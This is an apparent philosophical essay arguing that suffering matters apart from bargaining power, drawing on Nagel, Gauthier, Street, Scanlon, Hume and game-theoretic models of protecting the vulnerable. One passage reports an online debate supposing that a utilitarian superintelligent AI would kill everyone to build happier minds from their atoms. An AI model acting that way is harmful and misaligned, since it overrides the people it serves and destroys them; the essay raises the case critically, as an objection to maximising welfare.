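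Vinding goes further than Hume and accepts open individualism, the view that all conscious beings are in some sense the same person, so that the captive's pain is as much the man's own as his pain tomorrow. Vinding argues that for someone who believes this, ordinary egoism is as arbitrary as caring about one's own suffering only on Tuesdays. Even an egoist would then have a reason to care about the captive's pain, but most people are more certain that torturing a captive is wrong than that they and the captive are one person. Doubt about the self also doesn't have to make us more generous. Someone who came to think that he was only loosely connected to his future self might just care less about his own old age.

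The philosopher Peter Singer defends the principle of equal consideration of interests, which demands more than consistency. It requires us to give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them, and Singer holds that any being able to suffer has interests. The principle can favour unequal shares, such as giving more of the painkillers to someone with severe burns than to someone with a headache. An egoist can reject the principle without contradicting himself, so it too needs support from some claim about why pain matters.

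None of these arguments therefore refutes a consistent egoist. But if he could stop his neighbour's agony by pressing a button beside his bed, he would have to believe that the agony gave him no reason at all to press it, which is much harder to believe than Nagel's conclusion. Nagel also fairly complains that philosophers who ask for a proof of altruism seldom ask for a proof that we should avoid our own pain.

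### The wrong kind of reason

Critics object that the bargaining view gives people the wrong kind of reason to behave decently. The view may still seem attractive because it is meant to give even an egoist a reason.

In an example from the debate over Gauthier's theory, a bored egoist beats up a homeless man asleep in an alley for fun and gets away with it. It is doubtful that the bargain covers homeless people if they have little to offer. If it does cover them, then on Gauthier's theory the attacker has made a mistake about his own advantage. The homeless man would have insisted on a rule against such beatings before he agreed to cooperate, and someone disposed to break that rule risks losing the benefits of cooperation. The victim's pain matters only indirectly, because it explains why he would have insisted on the rule.

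This makes the beating the same kind of mistake as saving too little for retirement, only more complicated. But someone who feels guilty about a beating seems to think about what he did to the other man, and hardly about what he himself stood to lose. We also respond differently to a beating than to people's mistakes about their own interests. If a woman with cancer refuses chemotherapy and relies on a homeopath, we may try to change her mind, but we don't punish her.

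A defender of the theory could reply that the reasons for having a rule need not be anyone's reasons for following it. A judge convicts an attacker because the law forbids assault, without reviewing why parliament passed the law. Similarly, a person who has accepted Gauthier's bargain might refuse to beat anyone simply because it is wrong, and never think about her own advantage. She would then think more like an ordinary decent person. But if she asks why it is wrong, the answer still concerns her own prospects. If she would have done better without the rule, she would have nothing to regret about beating a man, although his injuries would be the same.

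In the converse case, a system can bargain but has no consciousness. We would benefit from cooperating with it, and it strongly "prefers" that nobody take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert, even if it would never find out. Under Gauthier's theory, we could have the same type of reason to leave our gummy bears at home as we have not to beat up a homeless man, and we should feel the same type of guilt if we took them. Under Singer's principle, the system has no interests for us to consider because it cannot suffer.

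The captive can suffer but has no power to bargain. If the bargaining view therefore gives the captive no claim on us, but gives one to the system because it can bargain, even though it cannot suffer, then bargaining power is probably not what we care about when we ask whom we can wrong.

Gauthier's defenders might point out that we already have duties to things that feel nothing. For example, it is usually wrong to break a contract with a company. But the company's employees, customers and owners can suffer if we break the contract, and we can explain most of the duty by the effects on them. We might also have good reason to keep our word to the system in the desert, since we want its help. But it seems wrong to treat a broken promise about gummy bears as the same sort of thing as a beating.

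### Concern that grows out of cooperation

In "The Liberal Individual", a chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier suggests that people who cooperate on good terms will naturally come to care about one another, rather than keep their bargains in a cold and calculating spirit. This is most likely when they do something together that none of them could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. A player may join for her own advantage, as people often begin friendships because they enjoy them, but can come to want the others to do well for their own sake. It may also take less effort to care about other people's preferences directly than to keep working out how each one bears on an agreement.

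Even partners with almost nothing in common might develop some fellow feeling. Each has a reason to be grateful, because the other could have betrayed them and did not. We might feel a little of this towards the system in the desert, whether or not it is conscious.

This is a good answer to the charge that Gauthier's people must be heartless, but a weaker answer to the objection about reasons. Suppose a violinist has come to care about the cellist beside her. When he is in pain, she wants to help him because he is in pain. If she is right to treat his pain as a reason in itself, we no longer need the bargain to explain why it matters. If his pain gives her a reason only because she cares about him, the attacker in the alley, who cares about nobody, has no such reason. Such concern also depends on human psychology and tends to favour people we work with, so it may not reach a stranger asleep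 in an alley.

Gauthier's defenders can also say that his theory is realistic, because people often act morally with reluctance. We often keep promises we wish we had not made, and pay taxes we would rather not pay. Gauthier's theory explains why duty then feels like a sacrifice. A constrained maximiser really does give something up when she keeps an agreement she could profitably break. A theory on which moral people do what they care about most would make this conflict harder to understand.

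That is a merit of the theory, though Nagel can explain the conflict too. B's pain may give A a reason to hand over his last painkiller, but A will still have a headache afterwards. And not every duty feels like a sacrifice. Most people who walk past a sleeping man do not feel that they are giving something up by not beating him. Gauthier's egoist might, and he would have reason to look for ways to do less than his share without losing other people's cooperation.

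If all our reasons depend on what we care about, the bargaining view has another advantage. A critic can then say that an attacker who ignores his victim's pain lacks a concern most of us have, but not that he has overlooked a reason. Gauthier at least tries to give the attacker a reason. Nagel rejects the assumption and thinks the victim's pain gives the attacker a reason whether or not he cares about it, just as a fact can be true whether or not anyone believes it. So the objection about the wrong kind of reason is most powerful for people who already think we can have reasons that don't depend on what we care about.

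### From a reason to a total

Nagel's argument, if it works, shows that another person's pain gives us a reason to relieve it, but not how strong that reason is. Someone could accept that a stranger's pain matters and still give his own pain ten times the weight. Rachels argues for the stronger conclusion that I have just as much basic reason to promote your hedonic well-being (how pleasant or unpleasant your experiences are) as to promote my own. Sidgwick also saw that impartiality requires more than one premise. He derived the duty of benevolence from the claims that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not merely at some part of it.

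Adding people's suffering together requires another premise. Suppose a doctor can relieve either one patient's severe burns or the mild headaches of 500 others. Each patient's pain gives her a reason to help that patient, but it doesn't follow that the 500 small reasons together outweigh the one big reason, or that they don't. A utilitarian can accept every step of Nagel's argument and add the reasons together, if she can compare the pains. Someone else can also accept every step but hold that the doctor should help whoever is suffering most, since no one with a headache is as badly off as the patient with burns.

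Classic utilitarians also assume that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering. Nagel's view that pleasure is good and pain is bad leaves this open, and Vinding complains that utilitarians rarely defend it. He discusses Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose people can live wonderful lives only if one child stays locked in a filthy basement. Many readers think that no amount of happiness for the others could justify the child's suffering.

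Finally, a utilitarian needs the claim that we must always do what produces the best total. Nagel denies that utilitarianism or any other single principle covers all our reasons, and he allows for agent-relative reasons, such as those that come from our own projects. Sidgwick became a utilitarian, but he recognised that his axiom of benevolence was not enough to establish utilitarianism. He wrote that for someone who already believes in independent duties of truthfulness or justice, the axiom shows only that the utilitarian principle is one moral principle among others. He had to argue separately that those duties depend on the utilitarian principle.

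We can condemn the man on the island without settling any of this. There is only one victim, so we don't need to add up suffering across people. Even if the man gave his own slight amusement ten times the weight of an equal amount of the captive's suffering, the captive's agony would still give him a much stronger reason to stop than to continue.

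## The argument against taking suffering as bad in itself

The case against the man on the island now depends on the claim that agony is bad whoever feels it. A critic can argue that we would believe this even if it were false, or that it gives no reason to someone who doesn't care. The critic can also object to how utilitarians apply the claim, since they seem willing to leave one person in agony to spare millions of others a small annoyance, and to replace everyone alive with happier beings.

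### The village elder

Nagel thinks we want pain to stop because it is bad. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) explains our conviction that pain is bad without assuming that it is. He finds it especially difficult to deny that one's own suffering is bad, other things being equal, but he wants to explain why this intuition is so strong instead of treating it as an axiom.

Bostrom compares the mind to a village whose members are a person's many drives and mental processes. The conscious self is the village elder, who coordinates the members' plans and deals with other villages. The elder has no strength of his own, and the others follow him only because they trust him to manage their affairs. If he keeps neglecting their interests, they will pressure him until he stops.

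They apply this pressure largely through pleasure and suffering, which Bostrom regards as reinforcement that we consciously feel. A self can accept pain for a while, as in marathon training. But if it kept choosing pain and got nothing for it, reinforcement would gradually change what it chose. The selves we actually have therefore give weight to pleasure and suffering in their decisions.

These selves also make the norms. In Bostrom's account, a group's norms develop through explicit or unspoken agreement, and powerful people have more say. Since everyone who takes part wants to avoid suffering, the norms will tend to protect them from it. A norm can do this without mentioning suffering. If a society values freedom, for example, people can use it to avoid pain. A society may also adopt norms that make its members miserable, perhaps because arguing for them looks noble. But the more miserable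 the norms make people, the more support a reformer can find, and people will probably call the reform moral progress.

This explains only why the norms protect those who made them. Bostrom suggests that people may extend the protection to others by generalising, especially if they have separately adopted a norm that moral rules should apply to everyone. Many people also feel compassion for outsiders. This compassion may come from a nurturing instinct that responds weakly to many things besides children, or it may help people make a good impression. If enough of those who shape the norms feel this way, the norms will give some weight to the suffering of beings who had no part in making them.

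Bostrom can also explain why this concern doesn't feel like bargaining. If something reliably leads to rewards, we can come to value it for its own sake, a process he calls "intrinsification". A person may at first avoid cruelty because it angers the neighbours, and later hate cruelty even when they won't find out.

This is a plausible account of how people could come to condemn the man on the island. But, as Sidgwick saw, explaining a belief need not discredit it. We can explain why people believe in tigers, but that explanation depends on there being tigers, which killed some of the people who failed to notice them. Bostrom's explanation doesn't require that suffering really is bad. To turn this difference into an objection, we need an argument that a belief that arose this way would be true only by luck.

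### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) makes an argument of this kind against realism. She defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including our desires and unreflective likes and dislikes.

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. An animal that sought out predators and attacked its own offspring would leave few descendants. Our ancestors therefore inherited tendencies to feel that some responses, such as protecting their young, were called for. These tendencies shaped the moral judgements that people later learned to put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that they ought to kill another male's offspring.

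She then asks realists how this influence is related to the truth about value. If they say there is no relation, then evolution has affected our judgements as wind and tides affect a boat headed for Bermuda. The boat would arrive only by luck. Our judgements about value would likewise be true only by luck, so most of them are probably false. We cannot rely on careful reflection to correct them, because we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, and evolution has influenced those too.

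Realists can say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who were good at detecting what is valuable. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and that the facts are better explained by a simpler one, that our ancestors' judgements helped them survive and reproduce by making them act in useful ways. A mother who feels that she must protect her child will protect it, whether or not it is independently true that she should.

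Pain may seem to be an exception, because its badness seems to be part of what it is. Street answers by imagining a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation from it. If we still call this sensation pain, it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. If we call it pain only while he minds it, its badness depends partly on his minding it, which Street counts as an evaluative attitude. She discusses only the reasons pain gives the sufferer. If realists cannot defend those, she argues, they have even less chance of showing that one person's pain gives other people reasons.

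Street still thinks pain is bad, but on her account it is bad because we take it to be bad and would continue to do so after reflection. This challenges the claim that nothing further explains why suffering is bad, but it doesn't make the badness of the captive's pain depend on his bargaining power. On one view that Street uses as an example, a person's reasons depend on the value judgements he would make after full reflection. If the man would still feel no concern for the captive, the captive's pain gives him no reason to stop. Nagel, by contrast, thinks the man has a reason to stop whatever his attitudes. The view Street describes makes that reason depend on the man's attitudes, but not on a bargain.

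### Whether evolution made us right about pain

Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that evolution could have led us to the truth about pain without giving us any special ability to detect value. Suppose that pain is usually bad for the person who feels it. Evolution made starvation and broken bones hurt, and because they hurt, we came to believe that they were bad. If pain is bad, making them hurt also made them bad, so evolution produced both the belief and the fact that makes it true.

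If pain is not usually bad, Skarsaune continues, then many of our beliefs about value are false. We would be wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that an operation is better with an anaesthetic. Realists would have to accept this whether or not evolution shaped those beliefs.

He also objects to Street's definition of realism. Disliking a sensation is different from judging that it is bad, and an animal with no concept of badness can still dislike being burned. Realists such as Nagel and Parfit accept that pain involves dislike or aversion, but they deny that its badness depends on anybody's *judgement* that it is bad. If a philosophical theory convinces a man in agony that his pain doesn't matter, they think he is mistaken. Street's patient doesn't count against their view, because once the drug has taken effect he no longer dislikes what he feels.

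Skarsaune's argument is a good defence of Nagel's kind of realism, but it doesn't show that pain is bad. As Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality*, Skarsaune tells us what follows if pain is bad. To show that it is, we have to rely on our conviction that pain is bad while deciding whether to trust that conviction. This may be legitimate, since we also can't show that our senses are reliable without relying on some of our perceptions. But Kahane argues that other people can then rely on their own deep convictions, such as the belief that they may put their children first.

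That is a problem for utilitarians who want to use evolution against their opponents. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer had argued that evolutionary explanations discredit our tendency to favour ourselves and our families, but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Kahane replies that we cannot apply this principle until we know what is good or bad for people, and that few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad. If such explanations discredit favouring one's family, they also discredit that belief, and utilitarians would have to count everyone's good equally without knowing what is good for anyone.

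The bargaining view faces a similar threat. Street's examples of judgements that evolution encouraged include that we have reason to promote our own survival, to return favours, and to shun or punish those who harm us. These judgements make it seem sensible to strike bargains and keep them. If their origin is a reason to distrust them, the bargaining theorist has no better foundation than the utilitarian.

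Both the bargaining theorist and someone who values an end to suffering can avoid this objection by becoming antirealists, as Street recommends. The bargaining theorist would then say only that certain terms would serve what the parties already value. The person who values an end to suffering could still condemn the man on the basis of her own considered values, without claiming that they are true independently of everyone's attitudes.

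### Feeling that pain is bad

Another reply to Street is that we don't need evolution to have made us good judges of value, because we can feel that pain is bad. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* similarly argues that we can reliably learn that pleasure is good through introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like. We can correctly learn what a dream is like through introspection even though its events never happened. The captive might likewise learn that his agony is bad, even if evolution has left him mistaken about much else.

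In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith argues that introspection cannot show that suffering is bad in itself. He imagines a nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, talking to someone who believes that we experience the goodness of pleasure directly. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that he can't be wrong about how it feels, but he still denies that anyone has a reason to promote it. The same reply works for pain, because describing an experience as terrible does not establish that anyone ought to stop it.

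If a defender of introspection says that "bad" simply means "feels like that", her argument rests mostly on that definition, which people who think freedom also matters will not accept. She could say instead that introspection detects a further fact beyond how the pain feels, but then Carlsmith sees no reason to trust it more than the intuition that kidnapping someone is wrong, which is not about pleasure or pain.

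Carlsmith is right that we can't refute a nihilist by pointing to a headache, so some hedonists lack the special proof they thought they had. But the nihilist has to believe that nothing counts in favour of moving his hand off a hot stove. Carlsmith himself grants that our convictions about the badness of pain are unusually strong, and his argument doesn't give us a stronger conviction to the contrary. A bargaining theorist can't safely use the nihilist's argument either, because the nihilist can also agree that everyone would sign certain terms and still deny that anyone has a reason to follow them.

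### A man who does not care

Suppose we could talk to the man on the island by radio but could not get to him. We tell him that the captive's suffering is bad. He agrees that the captive hates it and asks what that has to do with him. If we could promise to drop him a case of whisky in return for leaving the captive alone, he would immediately see a reason to do so. A bargain offers people something they already want, so it can influence someone who has no interest in morality.

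This suggests that the claim about suffering lacks authority over him. Carlsmith raises a general version of the problem. If badness is an ordinary fact about the world, such as how an experience feels, it isn't clear why it should have authority over our decisions. If it is something beyond such facts, it isn't clear how we could know about it.

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, which applies Scanlon's contractualism to charitable giving, says that on his theory we care about morality because we care about being able to justify ourselves to others. This answer will satisfy many people, but the man on the island doesn't care about justifying himself to others either.

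A realist can reply that a claim may be true without moving everyone who hears it. We already accept this about evidence. Someone who doesn't care whether his beliefs are true may keep believing the earth is flat, whatever photographs we show him. The photographs still give him a reason to change his mind, and his indifference is not evidence that the earth is flat.

A critic may answer that reasons for action are different because they must be able to guide the person who has them, but it isn't obvious why reasons for belief should differ in this way. If a person has only those reasons that appeal to something he already cares about, the same apparently holds for reasons for belief, and the photographs give the flat-earther no reason at all to believe the earth is round. Street thinks her argument does extend to reasons for belief, so she may accept something like this. But it is much harder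 to accept than the common-sense observation her argument began with, that some people are callous.

The bargain also helps the captive less than it seems to. He has no whisky to offer, and the man stops only because outsiders with something to offer happen to care. If other outsiders offered two cases for a more entertaining torment, the man would have the same kind of reason to make the captive suffer more. So the bargain has authority over the man in the sense that it can motivate him, but it can motivate him to increase the suffering as well as to stop it.

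The authority argument still matters in practice. Bostrom suggests that psychopaths may predict other people's moral reactions about as well as most people do, but lack the motives that most of us have internalised. Rewards and punishments may work on such people when moral argument does not. That is a good reason to arrange incentives for the man if we can, but it doesn't bear on whether the captive's pain is bad, and we wanted the incentives because the pain is bad.

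### Jones and the World Cup

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm, his hand is mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. We can't free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. A World Cup match is on the air with an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if we wait until the match ends. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the case during that year's tournament and joked that it failed as an appeal to common moral convictions. Most philosophers who discuss the case think we should rescue Jones immediately.

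A utilitarian has to add up the losses. Suppose that Jones loses 1,000 units of welfare by waiting, and that each viewer loses a thousandth of a unit by missing part of the match. If there are 100 million viewers, they lose 100,000 units when he is rescued, a hundred times what he loses if he is left there. With fewer than a million viewers, a utilitarian would rescue Jones, but it seems wrong for his rescue to depend on how many people are watching.

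Critics say that sums like this ignore that people live separate lives. If I put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, I get the benefit myself. But the viewers' enjoyment does nothing to compensate Jones for the shocks.

Scanlon's theory avoids the sum by comparing people's complaints one at a time. Each person can object to a principle for cases like this one only on the basis of how it affects them, so the viewers cannot combine their complaints. Jones can object to any principle that leaves him in agony. A viewer can object to one that interrupts the match, but Jones's burden is a million times as great as hers. She therefore cannot reasonably reject a principle that requires us to rescue him, but he can reasonably reject one that requires us to wait.

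If numbers never mattered, we would have no reason to save two strangers instead of one. Scanlon argues that numbers can break a tie. If all three would otherwise die and we gave each side an equal chance, the second person in the pair could complain that we had acted as if he weren't there. Rethink Priorities extends this argument to unequal harms. Suppose we can either save Nora's life or prevent some number of other people from becoming permanently paraplegic. If each additional person has to make some difference to what we do, there may be a number of people large enough that we should help them instead of Nora. But no number of people with paper cuts would be enough, because a paper cut is too trivial to count against a death.

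The complaint model also has trouble with small risks. Suppose we can either save Bob's leg or protect ten million people from a one-in-a-million risk of death. On the version Rethink Priorities finds most plausible, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much we would improve that person's prospects. If a life is worth 10,000 units and a leg 1,000, each of the ten million has a claim worth only 0.01. Bob's claim is far stronger, so on this view we should save his leg, even though about ten of the others will then die. Rethink Priorities argues on similar grounds that a contractualist should fund malaria nets before trying to reduce a tiny probability of human extinction, even if reducing that probability has a higher expected value.

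We might try to allow some adding up of harms across people and still rescue Jones. It seems reasonable to spare a million people shocks slightly weaker than his rather than spare him. But then it may seem just as reasonable to spare many more people shocks slightly weaker again. If we keep going, we eventually reach people who are only annoyed about missing a football match. Anyone who wants to rescue Jones has to reject one of these steps or deny that we can chain them together.

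So there are serious objections both to adding up harms across people and to refusing to do so. But the case doesn't count against the view that suffering is bad. Jones has a stronger complaint than the viewers because his shocks hurt so much, and if pain didn't matter, we could leave him where he was.

The case doesn't support the bargaining view either. Scanlon compares the size of one person's burden with another's. The Nash solution can't make that comparison because it has no common unit. Jones, lying under the equipment, also has no way to put pressure on the viewers. A contractarian could say that technicians would refuse to work there without a promise of rescue. But a burglar who got into the transmitter room and had the same accident would have no such promise, even though his shocks would hurt just as much.

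### Replacing people with happier beings

Maximising welfare could require something much worse than leaving Jones until the end of the match. In an online debate about what a superintelligent AI should aim at, one participant argued that a utilitarian AI would probably kill everyone, because it could use the atoms in our bodies to build minds that felt more pleasure. The participant would still prefer that outcome to a universe full of paperclips, but would oppose a project to build such an AI if there were a half-decent chance of something better.

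Suppose ten people can each expect 50 more units of welfare. If we killed them painlessly and without warning, we could use the same resources to create ten new beings with 100 units each. The ten would never agree, because each would lose everything. The table shows how the two options score under several versions of utilitarianism. For the last version, assume that each of the ten will suffer 5 units in an otherwise good life, and that the new beings will never suffer.

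| What counts | Keep the ten people | Replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's welfare | 500 | 1,000 |
| Only the welfare of people who already exist | 500 | 0 |
| Everyone's welfare, minus 60 for each killing | 500 | 400 |
| Only suffering | −50 | 0 |

Counting only people who already exist avoids the replacement, as the critic noted, but it gives no weight to the suffering of anyone born later. If we buried poisonous waste that would start leaking in two hundred years, the agony of its victims would not count against burying it. We could also count future people who will exist whatever we do, but most large decisions affect who will be born, so this would still leave out many future people.

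In the example, a penalty for killing rules out replacement only because the new beings aren't happy enough. If they had 120 units each, replacement would score 600 and again be the better option. Enough happiness could outweigh any finite penalty in this way. If the penalty were infinite and also applied to risks, we could never accept even the slightest extra chance of causing someone's death for a lesser benefit, so we would have to give up driving for pleasure. The critic also doubted that we could define the penalty without creating further problems.

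If only suffering counts, we have no reason to create the new beings, but we still have a reason to kill the ten. Preference utilitarians can reply that the ten want to go on living, but the new beings would have preferences too, perhaps stronger ones. The new beings might also be sad to learn how they came to exist, but the critic thought this sadness would be too slight to change the result.

Even a utilitarian who cares only about existing people may override their wishes. Carlsmith imagines Phoebe, a physicist who has signed a public declaration that nobody may put her in an experience machine without her consent. Her neighbour Allan decides that only pleasure and pain matter, so he kidnaps her while she sleeps and puts her in a machine, where she has more pleasure than before and believes she is still with her family. A hedonist can object that people like Allan usually do more harm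 than good. But most of us also think Allan wronged Phoebe by ignoring her refusal, however pleasant he made her life.

We could protect both Phoebe and the ten people by adding a rule against killing people or taking over their lives without their consent. We could still value welfare and try to increase it within that limit. But this would no longer be impartial utilitarianism, because we would sometimes have to accept less total welfare.

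The critic proposed a bargain in which the AI would build each person a separate utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. The other participant, who took utilitarianism seriously but was not a utilitarian, replied that utilitarians would find this almost as disappointing as a universe of paperclips, because it would produce so little of the possible welfare. That gives people who already exist little reason to reject the bargain.

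More troublingly, the critic admitted in the same exchange that people could create new low-status people to lord over, though they could not simulate anyone who already existed without that person's consent. The bargain would therefore stop Phoebe's neighbour from simulating her against her will, but he could still create someone new and hold them captive. A ban on replacing people does not help those victims unless we also think that their suffering counts.

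Of the four arguments, only those from explanation and authority bear on whether suffering is bad. Even these are mainly objections to the claims that its badness has no further explanation and that it gives everyone a reason to act, since Street agrees that pain is bad for the person who feels it. The transmitter room case is an objection only to adding up small benefits until they outweigh an agony. The replacement argument is an objection only to maximising welfare without regard to whose lives we end.

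## What bargaining gives those who have no power

The captive on the island is an extreme case, but Hume, who explained justice by its usefulness, noticed the problem in 1751. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagined a species of rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They would have no rights or property that we had to respect. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would protect them.

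Hume thought rules of justice exist because they are useful to society, and he saw no use in rules that restrain how we treat creatures who could never cause us trouble. He said animals are plainly such creatures. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted them to see those peoples in the same way, and that they had thrown off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. But if justice depends on a rough equality of power, it isn't clear what the Europeans got wrong, apart from their estimate of that power. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, notes that it is hard to know how Hume would have shown that their actions were unjust as well as inhumane.

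Hume could still appeal to the laws of humanity, but a case from the debate over Gauthier's theory leaves them out. Two men, Big and Little, can each make one happy day for himself or give the other man two. If both give, each gets two happy days instead of one, so they seem to have good reason to cooperate. But Big, who is an egoist, can also burn Little alive, which would give Big three happy days.

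An exchange of gifts gives Big only two days. At most, Little can give Big his two days and ask for nothing back, while Big makes a third day for himself. That gives Big three days, the same as he gets from the fire. Since no agreement gives Big more than he can take, he has no reason to make one, and without one Little has no protection.

Little's agony does not appear in this calculation. If it were ten times worse, Big would still get three happy days from burning him and at most three from any deal. If burning Little gave Big slightly less than three days, Little could save his life only by handing over nearly everything he could make. If Little had nothing to give, Big would burn him for anything more than the one happy day Big could make alone.

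Gauthier's proviso forbids profiting by making others worse off, but it does not protect Little because it limits only how people may treat those they mean to cooperate with. Big might have agreed to spare Little before he knew which of the two he would be, but he already knows that he is Big.

Gauthier accepted this kind of result. In *Morals by Agreement* he wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt 2022) quotes a similar list by the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, which includes children and future generations. Vallentyne says these groups are excluded because they offer today's able-bodied adults nothing those adults could not get unilaterally.

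If morality is a bargain among the powerful, being useful is not enough to earn protection. A hen lays eggs, but the farmer can take them without bargaining with her. Infants may grow up to help or harm the people who raised them, although a child who will die young cannot repay anyone. People born in two hundred years may be far more powerful than we are, but they cannot punish us for what we leave them. Critics call this problem the vulnerability objection.

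### A hundred men in order of strength

Most people are neither powerless nor all-powerful. In the Slate Star Codex post *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, Scott Alexander asks what people at every level of power would agree to. He imagines 100 men, from Mr. 1 to Mr. 100 in order of strength. They meet in random pairs, and the stronger man can always oppress the weaker at no risk. A god enforces any agreement they make.

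Suppose someone proposes a ban on harms in which the victim loses exactly what the oppressor gains, such as stealing $10. Mr. 25 is the stronger man in about 25 of every 100 meetings and the weaker in the other 75. Without the ban he loses 50 units on balance, so he would like everyone to sign it. Mr. 99 would not, because he gains 98 units on balance without it.

But Mr. 99 would welcome a ban on harms that cost the victim 100 times what the oppressor gains, such as breaking someone's ribs to relieve stress after a bad day. In 100 meetings he would gain 99 units as an oppressor and lose 100 in a single meeting as a victim. In general, Mr. n wins n meetings for every 100 − n that he loses. He therefore favours a ban on any harm that costs the victim more than

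n/(100 − n)

times what the oppressor gains.

A utilitarian would draw the line at 1, as Mr. 50 does. The stronger a man is, the worse a harm has to be before he wants to ban it. Alexander recognised this sort of exchange rate from working under a senior doctor. He had to arrive at nine every morning in case the doctor's early meeting finished on time, but it usually ran an hour late, so he wasted several hours of his own for each hour he saved the doctor.

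These preferences assume that everyone else would sign as well, and Mr. 100 never would, because he never loses. Mr. 99 wanted the ban on breaking ribs only as protection from Mr. 100. Without Mr. 100's signature, he would give up breaking weaker men's ribs and get no protection in return, so he refuses too. Mr. 98 then has no reason to sign, and the same reasoning applies to each man down to Mr. 2. Mr. 1 has nobody to oppress, so his signature hardly matters. The men therefore cannot agree even to stop breaking weaker men's ribs for a little relief.

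Weekly swaps collapse in a similar way when both traders know which week will be the last. Alexander calls his result stupid and suspects that perfectly rational people would find a way around it, but he does not know how. He considers another agreement, in which each man promises to respect the bans that weaker men want if the men above him do the same. This fails too, because Mr. 100 has no reason to join.

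Alexander also imagines a planet of perfect game theorists who live in peace until someone takes a census. Mr. 100 refuses to sign only because he is certain that nobody is stronger. If nobody knew how many men there were, even he might want protection in case someone was stronger. Some decision theorists argue that he should also consider stronger agents in other possible worlds.

### When the strongest man can lose

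Real fights are less predictable. Alexander suggests a variant in which a man's chance of winning is his share of the two men's combined strength, but he does not work it out. If we give Mr. n a strength of n, Mr. 100 beats Mr. 50 with a probability of 100/150, or two thirds. His average chance of losing to one of the other 99 men is

(1/99) × [1/101 + 2/102 + … + 99/199],

which is about 31 per cent. He wins the other 69 per cent of his fights. He would therefore be better off under a general ban on harms that cost the victim more than 0.69/0.31, or about 2.3, times what the oppressor gains. This number is a calculation from Alexander's assumptions, not a result he reports.

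The table shows how bad a harm has to be, as a multiple of the oppressor's gain, before each man prefers a general ban on it.

| Man | The stronger man always wins | The chance of winning is a share of combined strength |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mr. 25 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mr. 50 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Mr. 75 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Mr. 99 | 99 | 2.2 |
| Mr. 100 | No ban | 2.3 |

Everyone now has a reason to sign a ban on harms more than about 2.3 times as large as the gain to the person who inflicts them, as long as the ban takes effect only if everyone signs. Even Mr. 100, the strongest, wants the ban, so people no longer drop out one after another, starting with him. This supports Hobbes's idea that people will seek terms if even the strongest of them can lose. The ban is still not utilitarian, since it lets a man do twice as much harm as he gains, but it is much better than no agreement.

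However, the result depends on one ban covering everyone. Mr. 100 loses nearly half his fights with Mr. 99 but only one in 101 with Mr. 1. If he could negotiate with each man separately, he would want his agreement with Mr. 1 to ban only harms that hurt the victim more than 100 times as much as they benefit the attacker. If the men set the ratio for the general ban at 2.3, everyone from Mr. 3 upwards would do better under a version that did not protect Mr. 1. All the men would do better to leave out a Mr. 0, who, like the captive on the island, could never win a fight.

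Alliances might help the weak. Alexander points out that kings behave better when their subjects can combine to overthrow them, and he suggests that Bismarck may have introduced social welfare partly to make revolt less tempting. But the strong can form alliances too, and may use them to oppress the weak more effectively. Alexander hopes that uncertainty about which alliance would win might make everyone more willing to accept limits. That could help Mr. 1, who would add a little strength to any alliance he joined, but Mr. 0 would add none.

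### Taking turns at being helpless

Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who uses game theory to defend justice as mutual advantage, tries to include even people like Mr. 0. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that the vulnerability objection relies on the assumption that only people who contribute to the gains from cooperation are owed a share of them. He calls this the "Contribution Requirement" and thinks his theory can do without it. His argument rests on a model called the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game, which he later developed in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019).

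In the game described in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022), people meet in pairs, with different partners from round to round. One member of a pair may be a provider, who produces a good and offers the other a share. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the whole good. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider can safely keep everything. People move between these roles at random and do not know which round will be the last.

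Vanderschraaf shows that they can keep to the following rule. Everyone starts innocent, and a person becomes guilty by offering an innocent person less than half. Providers offer half to anyone who is innocent and nothing to anyone who is guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one, however generous.

An example shows why people might prefer this rule. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that a whole good is worth 1 and half a good is worth about 0.71. Suppose also that people are providers half the time and that four in ten recipients are inactive. If providers share with everyone, each person gets 0.71 in every round. If they share only with active recipients, they keep the whole good when they meet someone inactive but get nothing when they are inactive themselves, for an average of 0.62. Sharing with inactive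 people is a kind of insurance that everyone has reason to want.

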